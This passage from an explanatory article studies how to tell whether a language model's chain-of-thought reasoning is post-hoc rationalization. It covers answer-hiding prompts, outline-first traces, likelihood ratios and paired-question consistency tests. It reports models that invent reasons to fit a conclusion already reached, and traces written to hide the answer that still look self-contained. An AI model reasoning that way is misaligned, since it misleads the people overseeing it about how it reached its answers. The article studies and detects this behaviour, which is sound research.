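| Outline first | 30.3 | 33.3 | 40.8 |

These scores are rescaled to run from 0 to 100 and are not percentages. On each scale, 0 is the score for reasoning that the model wrote without seeing the answer, and 50 is the middle score among the four methods.

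Telling the model to hide the answer lowered the lexical score by only 3 to 4 percent, and adding a threat didn't lower it further. The trajectory score rose by about 11 percent, while the probabilistic score fell slightly. Before rescaling, the average entropy gap was 0.023 for reasoning written without the answer, 0.315 with the neutral prompt and about 0.347 with either instruction to hide the answer. Even if the rise isn't real, the gap remained far above the level for reasoning written without the answer.

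There are good reasons to doubt the rise. A February 2026 preprint reported that hiding the answer increased both probabilistic anchoring and a different middle measure, based on how entropy varied over the trace. When Peng and colleagues reran the analysis against an answer-free baseline, the increase was no longer robust, and they retired the entropy measure, partly because it tracked trace length. The abstract in the conference listing for *Measuring and Mitigating Post-Hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* still describes the old measures and calls the instruction counterproductive.

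The new result is also smaller in a check with an 8-billion-parameter model, where the trajectory score rises only from 49.6 to 50.8, or to 50.4 with the threat. All four lexical scores in that check are identical to those in the table above, so the larger model probably rescored the smaller model's traces instead of writing its own. If so, the check provides little evidence about how larger models behave when they have to hide an answer.

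### Does avoiding an answer keep it in mind?

Peng and colleagues offer a hypothesis for the rise, based on a theory from psychology. People who try not to think of a white bear tend to think of it more, because they have to keep checking whether they are thinking of it. Similarly, a model that must not reveal an answer may have to keep track of the answer to avoid it, and this may influence what it writes. If the hypothesis is right, a model told to hide the answer should attend to it more while reasoning, and probes should recover the answer more easily from its activations. Peng and colleagues haven't tested either prediction.

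Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026), in *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, provide some indirect evidence from three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They told the models not to mention a concept, such as a knife in a description of a kitchen. The models never used the forbidden words, but probes could still detect the concept much more easily than when the prompt left it out. This is partly expected because the prompt had just named or described the concept. Probes detected it best when the prompt asked the model to mention it, which contradicts the strong version of the white-bear theory. However, Mann, Saxena and Tandon (2025), in *Don't Think of the White Bear*, found that forbidden concepts rebounded right after the instruction, and more strongly when a longer distracting text followed.

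Ramnauth and Scassellati also found that the models' writing was closer in meaning to a forbidden concept than to one the prompt hadn't raised. When told not to mention self-harm, for example, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning. The average difference was small, so a reader would struggle to spot it in a single text.

Part of the rise in trajectory anchoring may have a simpler explanation. If a trace states the answer early, a model reading the rest of it has about the same uncertainty whether or not it is also shown the answer separately. That gap in uncertainty stays larger when the trace withholds the answer, even if the writer relied on the answer just as much. Hiding the answer could therefore raise the score by itself, without any monitoring. Other factors must also affect the score, because the outline-first traces share fewer words with the answer and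 still have a smaller gap.

### Writing an outline first

In Peng and colleagues' alternative, the model first writes a numbered outline that describes each step without its result. A line might read "calculate the ratio" but not "calculate 0.5". Each line has one of eight labels: plan, retrieve, infer, evaluate, summarise, backtrack, reflect or branch. The model then writes the full reasoning from this outline. For the library, the model might write an outline that suits either recommendation: list what each option requires of staff, compare the yearly costs, and check whether anything outweighs the difference.

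Compared with the neutral prompt, this lowered the lexical score by 28 percent, the trajectory score by 30 percent and the probabilistic score by 22 percent. The traces were almost the same length, so length alone doesn't explain the lower scores. But most of the dependence remained. The model still has the answer in its context while it writes both the outline and the reasoning, and the choice of steps can favour one conclusion.

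Peng and colleagues also swapped the visible answer for another and had the model write the reasoning again. The wording changed almost as much with an outline as without one (0.799 against 0.812, where higher means more change). They don't report how much the wording changes when the model rewrites the reasoning with the same answer, so it is unclear how much of the change the new answer caused. They also didn't have a model write the reasoning from the outline alone, a test that would show whether the outline can replace the answer.

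The outlines also gave better training results. Qwen3-8B scored 56.3 on a test of open-ended questions after training on outline-first reasoning, compared with 50.8 after training on neutral reasoning. Training on reasoning that hid the answer raised the score on the same test slightly, to 51.5, but lowered the model's score on long conversations from 38.2 to 35.5. The outlines may help for reasons unrelated to anchoring, such as better organisation.

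Other developers are trying both approaches. *Is More Privileged Information Better?* (2026) proposes showing the teacher model the structure of a solution instead of the full text. *Learning to Plan by Looking Back* (2026) still relies on prompt instructions to keep hindsight out of ideas that a model derives from known solutions, though it also tests whether the ideas help solve the problem.

### When a known answer changes the tone

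Knowing the answer can also make a model sound more confident. In *Why Does Self-Distillation (Sometimes) Degrade the Reasoning Capability of LLMs?*, Kim, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model 100 maths problems that it usually got wrong. They counted how often it used ten words associated with doubt, including "wait", "maybe" and "check".

| What the model saw | Accuracy | Tokens per response | Doubt words per response |
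|---|---|---|---|
| The problem only | 30% | 13,054 | 182.5 |
| The problem and a written solution | 78% | 12,036 | 159.8 |
| The problem, the solution and the reasoning behind it | 98% | 1,873 | 8.8 |

Much of the drop in the last row comes from shorter responses, but the rate of doubt words also fell, from about 1.4 to 0.5 per hundred tokens. With only the written solution, the rate barely changed, at 1.3, although the model got far more problems right. A model can therefore be given a solution and still write almost as hesitantly as one that is working the problem out. Hesitation is poor evidence that the writer didn't know the answer, especially if developers have trained the model on deliberately inserted doubts, though a confident tone might suggest that it did.

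### What a clean text leaves open

Someone who has only the text can compute only the lexical measure, by comparing the text's wording with its stated answer, and a paraphrase can defeat that measure. Computing the two deeper measures requires a model's token probabilities and a candidate answer to test. A reader could use an open model to score text from a closed one, but Peng and colleagues haven't shown that the scores would be reliable.

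Even with the probabilities, a high score for giving the answer away is hard to interpret, because sound reasoning also makes its answer predictable. If a trace correctly works out that nine eggs at $2 each bring in $18, the answer "18" should be easy to predict. Wang and colleagues kept the traces that made the finished text most predictable because they considered those the best. Cetin and colleagues rewarded explanations that made the solution more likely, but penalised wording that a student who hadn't seen the solution would find improbable. High predictability can therefore indicate a good argument or a leaked answer, so comparing traces for the same question and answer is more informative than judging one score alone.

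A low trajectory score can also be misleading. The score compares a model that has been shown the answer with one that hasn't, but a model can also reach the answer itself before it starts reasoning. If it has already computed that an iPhone doesn't belong at Iwo Jima, showing it the answer should barely change its next tokens, so its reasoning could be entirely post-hoc and still score near zero. The experiments show how a small model's reasoning depends on an answer supplied in the prompt, and the results may not apply to answers that a larger model reaches by itself.

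Peng and colleagues also asked Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 to rate how well 500 traces per method stood on their own, giving them the question and the trace but not the answer. Both rated the traces slightly higher when the model had been told to hide what it knew. Claude Opus 4.6 gave these traces 4.44 out of 5, against 4.38 for the neutral ones, and GPT-5.4 gave them 3.69 against 3.58. The differences are small enough to be chance, but neither judge found the reasoning less self-contained when the answer was hidden. A remark about "the provided response" would show that the writer already had an answer, but the absence of such remarks is only weak evidence that the writer had none, because a prompt, a summariser or a polished final response can leave them out without changing how the model reached its answer.

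## How much does one leftover prove, and what does a second version add?

A text without leftovers may still be post-hoc. A leftover is evidence of post-hoc reasoning, but how strong that evidence is depends on how often similar wording appears in faithful reasoning. Forensic scientists face the same problem with physical traces. Glass on a suspect's jacket is weak evidence linking them to a smashed window if most people in the area have glass on their jackets.

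They measure the strength of such evidence with a *likelihood ratio*. ENFSI's *Guideline for Evaluative Reporting in Forensic Science* (2015), issued by a network of European forensic laboratories, defines this as the probability of the finding if one claim is true, divided by its probability if a competing claim is true. For a leftover in a reasoning trace, it is

$$\text{LR} = \frac{P(\text{leftover}\mid\text{post-hoc})}{P(\text{leftover}\mid\text{faithful})}$$

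A ratio of 1 means the leftover is equally likely either way, so it supports neither explanation. ENFSI calls a ratio between 2 and 10 weak support and one between 10 and 100 moderate support. The Forensic Science Regulator's *Forensic science activities* (2026), which applies in England and Wales, is stricter and treats ratios up to about 3 as no help.

How much a leftover proves depends on the alternative explanation. ENFSI warns examiners not to choose an alternative just because it makes the likelihood ratio large. If we compare post-hoc reasoning with a model that never considered another answer, a leftover looks like strong evidence of post-hoc reasoning, because the other model would rarely write one. If the alternative is a model that changed its answer for a good reason, the ratio may be close to 1, because that model also leaves old wording behind.

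The Regulator also treats where a trace came from and what somebody did as separate questions. Glass from the broken window may be on a person's jacket even if they only walked past. Similarly, a leftover can be strong evidence that a text once had a different conclusion but weak evidence that the model invented its reasons afterwards.

### Rival explanations

Suppose a memo recommends the hosted service but describes the decision as a matter of keeping control. The mismatch could come from post-hoc reasoning or from an honest change of mind, such as one prompted by the cost of the technician's time.

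The wording may also come from the prompt. If the user wrote "we want to keep control of our costs", the model may have repeated the phrase without ever favouring the server. A reader who sees only the memo can't rule this out.

An apparent leftover may also be a habit learned in training. A model may call any technical job "easier than it sounds" because the phrase is common in technical advice. Phrases that sound like corrections can be habits too, as Boggia's counts of "not X, but Y" suggested.

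Careless writing can produce the same mismatch. In the "Bernie" question, the model dated a fraud to the mid-2000s and then accepted it as a fit for the mid-1980s. It may have just compared the dates badly.

Finally, the longer a text is, the more likely it is to contain, by chance, a sentence that looks like a leftover. If each sentence in a faithful trace had a 1 percent chance of looking like one, a trace of 50 sentences would have about a 40 percent chance of containing at least one such sentence. For only 2 percent of 50-sentence traces to contain such a sentence, the chance per sentence would have to be about 1 in 2,500.

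All these explanations add to the ratio's denominator. Even if each is less likely than post-hoc reasoning, together they may still produce most of the leftovers that readers find.

### A worked example

This illustrative calculation starts from the 789 annotated traces with correct answers that Angdembay and colleagues analysed. Of these, 107 were labelled post-hoc and 682 faithful. So before anyone checks a trace from this set for leftovers, the probability that it is post-hoc is 107/789, or 13.6 percent.

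Now suppose that 14.4 percent of the post-hoc traces contain a leftover, which is about 15 traces. If 2 percent of the faithful traces also contain one, that adds about 14. A reader who collects every trace with a leftover will have about 29, of which roughly half are post-hoc. The same calculation in odds is

$$\frac{107}{682}\times\frac{0.144}{0.02}\approx 0.157\times 7.2\approx 1.13$$

Odds of 1.13 to 1 correspond to a probability of 53 percent. The table shows how the result changes with the *false-alarm rate*, the share of faithful traces that contain a leftover.

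| False-alarm rate | Likelihood ratio | Probability of post-hoc reasoning, leftover found | Probability of post-hoc reasoning, none found |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 57.6 | 90% | 12% |
| 2% | 7.2 | 53% | 12% |
| 10% | 1.44 | 18% | 13% |
| 14.4% | 1 | 13.6% | 13.6% |

A leftover could therefore be nearly decisive or worthless, depending on a number that a reader can't learn from one text. Finding no leftover barely changes the probability in any row, because most post-hoc traces in the example don't contain one.

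With a false-alarm rate of 2 percent, leftovers are seven times as common in post-hoc traces as in faithful ones, yet nearly half of the traces that contain one are faithful. This is because the ratio must be multiplied by the starting odds, which here strongly favour faithful reasoning. Concluding from the ratio alone that a trace with a leftover is seven times as likely to be post-hoc as faithful is what the Forensic Science Regulator calls the prosecutor's fallacy.

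Those odds are different when the answer is wrong. The annotators labelled 233 wrong-answer traces unfaithful and 281 faithful. If the ratio of 7.2 applied to these traces as well, a leftover would raise the probability of unfaithful reasoning from 45 to 86 percent.

The 14.4 percent is also uncertain. It is the share of post-hoc traces that Shen and colleagues' annotators attributed to a revision of prior conclusions, with right and wrong answers combined. The annotators could recognise post-hoc reasoning only by visible signs, so the rate among all post-hoc traces, including those that looked faithful, is probably lower. If that rate were 5 percent, with the false-alarm rate still at 2 percent, a leftover would raise the probability to only 28 percent. The 107 traces may also include some with disconnected steps instead of post-hoc reasoning, since the label covers unfaithful traces in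 general.

Shen and colleagues' data can't show the false-alarm rate, because the annotators gave reasons only for traces they had judged unfaithful. A related measurement suggests it could be high. In *Detection Is Not Enough*, Hegde (2026) built an automatic check for signs of trouble within a single trace, such as false equations and unexplained numbers. On school maths problems solved by Llama 2 7B, an old and weak model, the check flagged about half of the traces with wrong answers and 18.3 percent of those with right answers. A flag therefore has a likelihood ratio of about 2.7 in favour of a wrong answer.

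The 18.3 percent figure is not an estimate of how often faithful traces contain leftovers, because Hegde's figures concern correctness and the check also uses general features of the wording. The check also can't distinguish a false equation that the model leaves uncorrected from one that it corrects, as in "12 × 4 = 46 ... no, 48". A leftover counter with the same weakness would treat an honest, explicit correction as a suspicious contradiction.

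*A guide to ISO 21043 forensic sciences* (2025), which explains the international standard for forensic work, calls for methods that examiners have calibrated and validated under casework conditions. To test leftovers this way, readers would mark ordinary outputs from the model being examined, without knowing which traces are post-hoc, and researchers would count how many faithful traces the readers marked.

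### When a text has several leftovers

The library memo has at least five leftovers, but they probably have a common cause, so multiplying their ratios would overstate the evidence. Once a writer starts out in favour of the server, the reassuring tone and the excuse about security updates follow naturally. In the example, two independent leftovers with a ratio of 7.2 each would have a combined ratio of about 52 and raise the probability from 13.6 to 89 percent. If the second leftover nearly always accompanies the first, it adds almost nothing, and the probability stays near 53 percent.

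The Regulator warns against this kind of double-counting when experts combine findings. Two leftovers are more informative when they would have to come from different processes. The mismatch between Ginsburg's published text and the dissenters' quotation of it is an example.

### Asking the question backwards

Goodacre could interpret Herod's grief because he had Mark's version to compare with Matthew's. A researcher studying a language model can produce a second version by asking the model a related question whose answer has to agree with its first answer.

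Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues did this in *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful*. They wrote 4,834 pairs of yes/no questions comparing things such as places, books, films and people. In each pair, such as "Is X south of Y?" and "Is Y south of X?", one answer must be yes and the other no. They asked each question ten times.

One pair concerned the Ajay River in India and the Salar de Arizaro, a salt flat in Argentina. When asked whether the river was south of the salt flat, Gemini 2.5 Flash reasoned that India is in the northern hemisphere and Argentina in the southern, and correctly answered no. When asked whether the salt flat was south of the river, it often reasoned that "south of" means little for places on different continents, and wrongly answered no. In a larger sample of 200 responses to each question, it answered no 198 times to the first and 126 times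 to the second.

Neither argument contains a leftover, and each looks reasonable by itself. Only comparing them shows that the model used a different standard for each question.

Models can also contradict themselves by chance, so Arcuschin and colleagues flagged a pair of questions only if it met three conditions. The model's accuracy on the two questions had to differ by at least 50 percentage points. The model had to lean towards yes or towards no across similar questions. And it had to do worse on the question whose correct answer went against that lean. The table shows the share of pairs they flagged.

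| Model | Pairs flagged |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 7.42% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 6.54% |
| Qwen 32B | 4.50% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 2.17% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 2.09% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, no extended thinking | 1.84% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 1.23% |
| ChatGPT-4o | 0.49% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet v2 | 0.45% |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.37% |
| DeepSeek R1 | 0.37% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 64,000 thinking tokens | 0.25% |
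| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.14% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, up to 1,024 thinking tokens | 0.04% |

These models date from 2024 and 2025, and the rates may not apply to current ones. The 2026 edition of the paper uses a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, but only to check the labels. We also can't assume that newer models do better, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet without extended thinking had four times the rate of its predecessor.

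More reasoning didn't always help. With a small thinking budget, Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes declined to answer because it lacked information. With a large budget, it wrote longer traces on some of the same questions and invented reasons to answer yes or no.

There is reason to be cautious about the lowest rates. For the eight models with the lowest rates, Arcuschin and colleagues sampled many more responses, and on average 76 percent of the flagged pairs still met the conditions, so about a quarter were probably noise. They also estimate that 2 percent of their pairs are ambiguous despite repeated filtering. Ambiguity doesn't always make a model contradict itself, but it could explain some of the flagged pairs in models with rates below 2 percent. It probably doesn't explain GPT-4o-mini's results, because that model still had a rate of 9 percent on a separate set of geographical questions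 designed to be less ambiguous.

A harder objection is that rewording a question may change which facts a model recalls. If the model recalls a different release date for a film depending on whether the film comes first or second in the question, it can reason honestly from each date and still contradict itself. In a typical model with enough flagged pairs to analyse, about half the pairs showed inconsistent facts and no change of argument. Arcuschin and colleagues suspect that the models chose facts to suit their answers, but acknowledge that they haven't established which caused which. In about 18 percent of the pairs, the model used the same facts both times and changed only its argument, which different recall can't explain.

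There is also some evidence from inside one model, Llama 3.3 70B. A probe reading the model's activations from the prompt accounted for about two-thirds of the variation in how strongly the model leaned towards yes, on types of question the probe had not seen in training. The lean therefore exists partly before the reasoning starts, although this doesn't show that the model had fixed its answer to any particular question.

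The test works best for exposing unreliable reasoning. If a model produces arguments for contradictory answers, at least one argument is wrong, and a reader should distrust both until they know which. Consistent answers prove less, because a model can give the right answer with made-up reasons both times. The test also needs questions with definite answers. For the library, a researcher could swap the order of the two options and see whether the recommendation follows the order, but a model might reasonably weigh the considerations in a close decision differently each time.

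### Changing a number

Reversing a question tests whether two answers agree, while changing one of its numbers tests whether the method the model stated predicts what it will do next. Hegde tried this with the same Llama 2 model and maths problems.

In the problem about ducks that lay 16 eggs a day, Llama 2 multiplied 16 by the three eggs eaten at breakfast, subtracted three and then four, and multiplied the resulting 41 by the price of $2. It answered $82, but the correct answer is $18. Every line of arithmetic is correct, so checking the trace for internal contradictions finds nothing wrong.

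Hegde's program turned the trace into a formula, changed the price to $5 and calculated the formula's prediction, 5 × 41 = $205. It then asked the model the changed question, and the model answered $450. The stated method did not predict the model's answer, so the test "refuted" the trace. If the model had answered $205, the test would have "supported" the trace.

The table gives the results for the 847 traces that the program could test.

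| Result | Right answers (268) | Wrong answers (579) | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supported | 54.5% | 16.4% | 3.32 in favour of a right answer |
| Refuted | 45.5% | 83.6% | 1.84 in favour of a wrong answer |

Support raised the probability of a right answer from 31.6 to 60.6 percent, a likelihood ratio of 3.32, which is weak support on ENFSI's scale. Refutation lowered the probability to 20.1 percent, a ratio of 1.84 in favor of a wrong answer, which is below the scale's range for weak support.

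These ratios concern whether the original answer was correct, not whether the reasoning was faithful, so they can't replace the missing figures in the leftover calculation. A trace can describe exactly how the model reached a wrong answer. If the model repeats the same faulty method on the changed question, the test will support the trace, as it did for 95 of the wrong answers.

Refutation is weak evidence here mainly because Llama 2 is unreliable. It solved only 28.6 percent of the changed questions, so its answers often failed to match the prediction of a good trace. Hegde expects fewer false refutations from a stronger model but hasn't measured this.

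The method could provide more evidence about faithfulness if the researcher changed something that should not affect the answer. In Claude 3.5 Haiku's cosine calculation, for example, the written steps don't use the user's guess of 4. Changing that guess to 3 would amount to a hint test with a different hint. If the answer changed too, one could not have predicted that from the written steps, and it would be evidence that the answer depended on the guess.

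### What to check after finding a leftover

Someone who finds a suspicious sentence in a model's output can start with easy checks and move on to those that need more access. The checks below are in that order and use the example of the memo that recommends the hosted service but talks about control.

1. Write down which conclusion the sentence fits and the best innocent explanation for it, before searching for more. Then ask someone who doesn't know about the suspicion to mark anything odd in the memo. ENFSI recommends a similar precaution when an examiner already knows the results.

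2. Check the recommendation itself. If the hosted service really is cheaper once staff time counts, the memo may be badly edited but right. If the recommendation is wrong, that matters more to the library than how the model arrived at it, and it also makes unfaithful reasoning more likely.

3. Search the prompt, any attached documents and the earlier turns of the conversation for the odd wording. An earlier draft that favours the server would confirm the revision, while the same phrase in the user's own message would largely explain the leftover away.

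4. Read the raw trace if it is available. Look for the point where the recommendation changes and for a reason given there, such as the £4,680 cost of the technician's time. A summary of the trace may have dropped both.

5. Ask the same question many times in new conversations. If the model sometimes recommends the server, it is more plausible that it considered doing so here. If it often mentions control in memos that favour the hosted service from the first line, the phrase is probably a habit. A few runs can't establish that the wording is rare, though. Twenty clean memos are still compatible with a true rate of about 14 percent, which would make the leftover worthless in the worked example. It takes about 150 clean memos to show with 95 percent confidence that the rate is below 2 percent.

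6. Change the possible causes one at a time, and run each version several times. If the memo says that staff costs decided the matter, halve the technician's hourly rate to £15, which brings the yearly cost down to £2,340. A model that still recommends the hosted service, now for a different reason, probably wasn't relying on the cost. If the prompt mentions that the director likes the hosted service, remove that sentence and see whether the recommendation changes.

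7. With an open model, cut the trace just after the leftover and ask for an answer, as Lanham and colleagues and Scalena and colleagues did. If the model recommends the server at that point and the hosted service later, the leftover probably does reflect an abandoned answer. Cutting out the reasoning altogether shows whether the model needed it, but not whether the reasoning was faithful. The experiments in *Unveiling Confirmation Bias in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2025) found that answers mostly stayed the same without reasoning when the model held a strong initial belief, whereas unfaithful reasoning was more common when that belief was weak.
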